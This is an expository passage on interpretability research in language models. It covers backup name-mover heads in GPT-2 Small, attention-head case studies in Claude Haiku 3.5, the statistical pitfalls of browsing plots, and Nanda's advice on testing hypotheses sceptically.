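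He considers whether the final normalisation step could be responsible, since removing a head shrinks the residual stream and the normalisation then magnifies everything left in it. The magnification here is only about 4%, far too little to be the cause. It can matter more elsewhere. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that such rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

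The notebook's final exercise is to explain why the other heads change. Copy suppression explains the change in L10H7. Without L9H9, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculated that L10H7 and L11H10 together provide 39% of the compensation when all three name movers are missing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a more general answer. They gradually changed the signal from L9H6 and L9H9 from its normal value to its value for the opposite name, and measured the ten later heads in the circuit that this could affect. Seven of them contributed more as the signal weakened, in a nearly straight line with no threshold. On this account, the heads were already opposing the name movers in the intact model, and removing the name movers only ends that opposition. Ten heads on one task is a small sample,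 and three of them did not fit the pattern, but the result suggests that "backup" is a misleading name.

### Nanda's later view of such circuits

By 2025 Nanda counted this kind of work, which traces a behaviour through a model's heads and layers, among the field's past fads. He still thinks it is worth learning about and considers activation patching useful. His main complaint is that researchers had no obvious next step once they had found a circuit. Many heads are polysemantic, meaning they carry out several unrelated behaviours, so a label like "name mover" may describe only part of what a head does. The real mechanism also tended to be more complicated than the first account of it, and researchers lacked the tools to investigate further. He thinks enough papers have now shown that such circuits exist, so a new paper has to reveal something deeper and less obvious about the model. He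 recommends attribution graphs for new work on circuits.

The study of L10H7 probably meets that standard, since it began with an oddity in one narrow task and ended by explaining what the head does across ordinary text. The full circuit has been less productive, though Wang and colleagues did use it to design sentences that should confuse the model. Because the circuit works by detecting repeated names, they added a sentence that repeats the right answer, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. But they conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

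It is also unclear how far a circuit found in one model applies to others. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 Small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six do the name task with at least 98.9% accuracy. They looked for the smallest set of heads that reliably carries the answer, meaning that swapping in those heads' activations from another prompt also swaps the model's answer. GPT-2 Small needed three heads and each of the others needed two. When they required the swap to work more than 95% of the time, even the five other models differed, with some needing two heads and some three. In one of them, the number rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training.

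## What a plot cannot show, and the checks that follow it

Attention patterns are easy to misread because their rows and columns are labelled with words. In TransformerLens' Exploratory Analysis Demo, Nanda warns against assuming that a head that attends strongly to "Mary" is using the name. The pattern shows only that the head takes information from the residual stream at that position, where earlier layers may have put something that has little to do with the original token. For example, the full stop at the end of a sentence may hold a summary of the whole sentence, and a head that collects the summary might attend just as strongly to a question mark.

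### Why a head attended to the word "a"

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, traced an example of this in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. HeadVis is Anthropic's interactive tool for examining attention heads. One head in the middle layers mostly attends between names of places and people, but in one text it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The attention weight was 0.87 out of a total of 1.

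To find out why, the researchers split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. The largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia and had already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. A head in an earlier layer attended from "a" back to the nonprofit's name and wrote Zambia features into the residual stream at "a".

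If this explanation is right, the attention should depend on which country the text names. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so the head treats Zambia differently from most of them, but the researchers' original example was much stronger than usual. The attention pattern alone could not have explained this, because the word "a" has no particular connection to Zambia.

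The public version of HeadVis does not let users enter custom text or rank all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, and this investigation relied on both functions. A researcher can do both with a few lines of code on the models that TransformerLens supports.

Attention weights may not explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that they could often substitute very different weights without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen the substitute weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The main conclusions of both papers come from recurrent networks, an older design with a single attention mechanism, so they don't settle how to read the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small.

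### Behaviours that a few prompts miss

A plot also covers only the text the researcher chose. Anthropic researchers had studied a head in an early layer of Haiku 3.5 that helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one newline to the previous one. When Luger and colleagues looked at the head on a broad range of text, they found that it also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" followed by "776".

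They plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which these varied most, to check whether these were separate behaviours inside the head. The three behaviours formed separate clusters, which is good evidence that the head is polysemantic. Someone who plotted the head only on text with line breaks would have had no reason to suspect the other two behaviours.

In individual examples with years, the head's attention depended on a feature for "1" and a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested that the head would handle every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried one year after another in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature attributions had shown this limit, and a spot check with 1776 and 1945 would not have revealed it either. The paper offers no explanation for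 the limit.

Individual neurons can mislead in the same way. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an earlier language model, shared a theme, but that the theme changed with the dataset. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Nanda's plot of the 30 Othello positions that most activated one neuron carries a similar risk, which is one reason his follow-up test with a probe mattered.

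Looking at more text doesn't always produce a clear answer. Earlier work at Anthropic had identified a head in Haiku 3.5 that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. In ordinary text, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and the attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what it was doing. The same kind of plot that had separated the line-width head's behaviours showed one continuous cloud for this head.

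Feature attributions suggested a more general behaviour. The head seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it when the model is about to use it, whether in a dialogue or a sentiment classification. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour, but their description is too loose to test on every example, so they can say only that the handful they examined seem to fit. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an experiment should in principle be able to disprove any claim about a model's internals, and that many current claims don't meet this standard.

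### A guess tested on 185 sentences

The head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" was easier to test. In one text about basketball, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. Luger and colleagues guessed that the head attends between things that don't belong together. They wrote sentences to test this and found that it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" but not to "Modrić", who played for Real Madrid.

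They then generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in a particular country, though one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with no preference among the cities would attend most to the foreign one about 20% of the time.

The head's weights help explain the result. The researchers compared the query for each country with the keys for various cities using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and 0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head transforms the vectors, a country and its own cities have an average similarity of 0.17. The head therefore turns a positive similarity into a negative one, so a country's own cities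 receive less attention.

But when the researchers returned to natural text, many examples did not clearly fit. Some had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region with no odd one out. They concluded they had found only part of what the head does. Because all 185 sentences followed one template, the 98% is strong evidence about how the head handles lists of cities but weak evidence about the rest of its behaviour.

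### The case for looking anyway

Despite these difficulties, the researchers encourage anyone who studies attention to spend a few hours looking at heads in an open model, because "there's intuition that only comes from looking". They built the tool, so some enthusiasm is to be expected, but their results support the advice. They found the line-width head's other behaviours by browsing examples, without anyone having designed a test for them.

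In another of their examples, anyone relying on the induction score alone would have underrated several heads, because the score counts only cases where a head finds an earlier copy of the same token. While browsing a poem, the researchers noticed a head attending from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared earlier. The head was matching the sound at the end of the line, and otherwise worked like an ordinary induction head. They also found heads that matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle".

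### The brightest of 144 cells

Browsing also creates a statistical problem, because people notice whatever stands out. Suppose that a heat map shows one score for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, and that all the scores are pure noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest will still average about 2.6. For a head that the researcher had picked in advance, a score that high would be impressive, since it would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries. Among 144 heads it is what one should expect. The chance that at least one head scores above 2 is

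$$1 - 0.9772^{144} \approx 0.96$$

Fast plotting makes this worse. If a researcher spent two hours drawing 24 such heat maps of independent noise, the largest of the 3,456 scores would average about 3.6.

The noise comes from the choice of prompts, since the model computes essentially the same activations each time it runs on the same prompt. A head may look important on eight sentences because of something peculiar to those names or verbs. Real scores are neither independent nor exactly normal, so these figures are only a rough guide. They matter much more for the tenth-brightest cell in a heat map than for L9H9 in the name task, which had a large effect and which Wang and colleagues also found with many more prompts.

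One solution is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 144 heads below 5%, each head has to pass a test at the 0.05/144 level (about 0.00035), which requires a score of about 3.4. A simpler option is to pick the interesting heads on one set of prompts and measure them again on another. If the scores were noise, the top-scoring head's average score would drop from 2.6 on the first set to 0 on the second.

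### Hiding the real plot among fakes

Both solutions need a score, but researchers often notice a shape instead, such as a cluster or a diagonal stripe. Statisticians have a test for shapes, which is not part of Nanda's advice. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, modelled it on a police line-up. A computer generates 19 plots from data with no real structure and puts the real plot at a random place among them. A viewer who has not seen the real plot then picks the plot that looks most different. If the real data have no structure either, the viewer will pick the real plot 1 time in 20, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05.

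More viewers make the test stronger. If $K$ people judge the plots separately and $k$ of them pick the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{K} \binom{K}{i} \left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^i \left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{K-i}$$

For three correct picks out of five, this is about 0.001.

The viewer doesn't have to decide beforehand what to look for, so the test suits exploration, where the interesting feature is usually a surprise. The alternative, noticing two clusters and then testing for them on the same data, is invalid because the viewer chose the test after seeing the data.

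The hard part is making good fake plots. For a scatter plot of two scores per head, a researcher can shuffle one set of scores among the heads to break any link between the two sets. Shuffling the cells of a heat map would not show whether its brightest cell is a fluke, because the same value would appear in every fake. In the name task, a better method would be to randomly choose which name counts as the right answer for each prompt, then recompute every head's contribution. A head that really distinguishes the right name from the wrong one should stand out less in the fakes.

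Researchers can run a line-up on themselves only once for each plot, because afterwards they will probably recognise the real one. Someone who makes a plot every few minutes will usually have seen the real plot before thinking of a test, and will need a colleague to act as the viewer. Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010), in *Graphical inference for infovis*, also recommend a less formal exercise, the "Rorschach", in which people look at plots of random data to learn how much structure they tend to see in noise. Their example is a set of nine histograms with apparent peaks and gaps, all made from data drawn from a uniform distribution. Someone new to attention patterns could try this exercise, which would take little effort.

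*Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) still describes the line-up as the visual parallel to hypothesis testing. The line-up shares the main limitation of such tests. Picking out the real plot is evidence against the kind of randomness used to make the fakes, but it doesn't explain where the structure came from.

### Explanations of random networks

Interpretability researchers have recently begun to take false positives more seriously. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many locations at once.

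The paper does the same with a BERT model whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested many directions in its activations for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several passed the usual 5% threshold. Correcting for multiple tests should remove these, but a probe trained on the same activations also did better than chance, which is harder to dismiss. This is plausibly because even a random network preserves some information about which words it received. Beating chance is therefore not enough to support a claim about what a model has learned. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and checking that the trained one does better. Twenty randomised versions are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05.

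Testing against random networks does not help when several explanations fit the trained model equally well, which is the deeper problem according to the paper. This often happens when a model can produce the same behaviour in more than one way. For instance, GPT-2 Small's performance on the name task falls only slightly without L9H9, so a researcher who tested importance by removing one head at a time could easily underrate L9H9.

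Other work adapts standard statistical tools. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) selected 129 features using a method that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%, so about 13 of them could be spurious. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, researchers still have no consensus on how to judge larger claims, such as whether an interpretation is complete or will generalise.

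*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. This seems right and fits Nanda's separation of exploration from understanding. A researcher does not need a p-value for each of 24 plots made in an afternoon, but the plot that suggested a hypothesis shouldn't also count as its test.

### Nanda's checks

Nanda's advice on scepticism is less formal. In the TransformerLens notebook he describes two opposite traps. One is confusion, where a researcher gathers data without a hypothesis and doesn't know what to do with it. The other is dogmatism, where a researcher holds on to a wrong hypothesis and avoids experiments that might disprove it. Plotting constantly without stopping to think makes confusion likely, and a single beautiful plot can lead to dogmatism.

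Nanda suggests setting a timer for five minutes before testing a hypothesis and listing the ways it could be false. The researcher can spend another five minutes listing alternative explanations for the same observations, then design experiments to test the most serious items on both lists. Nanda also recommends tracking which results came before the hypothesis and which came after, because a successful prediction is more convincing than an explanation made up to fit existing results.

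Some of the alternative explanations should be mundane. He says novices often overlook ones such as the first MLP layer being important for every input, which is what he suspected in the name task. Running the same experiment on an unrelated task would be a way to check this.

Simple baselines serve a similar purpose. Nanda gives the example of a method for removing knowledge from a model. Its inventors believed it worked by adding a meaningful vector to the activations, but later researchers found that a random vector did just as well if it was large enough. For a plot, the equivalent might be to treat a randomly chosen head the same way as the interesting one. Nanda also advises including randomly selected examples alongside the striking ones in a write-up, so that readers can see what a typical case looks like.

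He is especially suspicious of exciting results because, he argues, most true results are not exciting, while a fair number of false ones are. When researchers try to explain something mysterious, he thinks they should put most of their probability on "something I haven't thought of yet".

Taken literally, this changes which experiments are worth running. Suppose a researcher gives a favourite explanation 20%, two rivals 10% each, and the unknown 60%. Ruling out both rivals raises the favourite only to 20/80, or 25%. Now suppose that the favourite predicts a result which would otherwise occur only one time in ten. If the prediction succeeds, the probability rises to

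$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 71\%$$

Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" was an experiment of the second kind.
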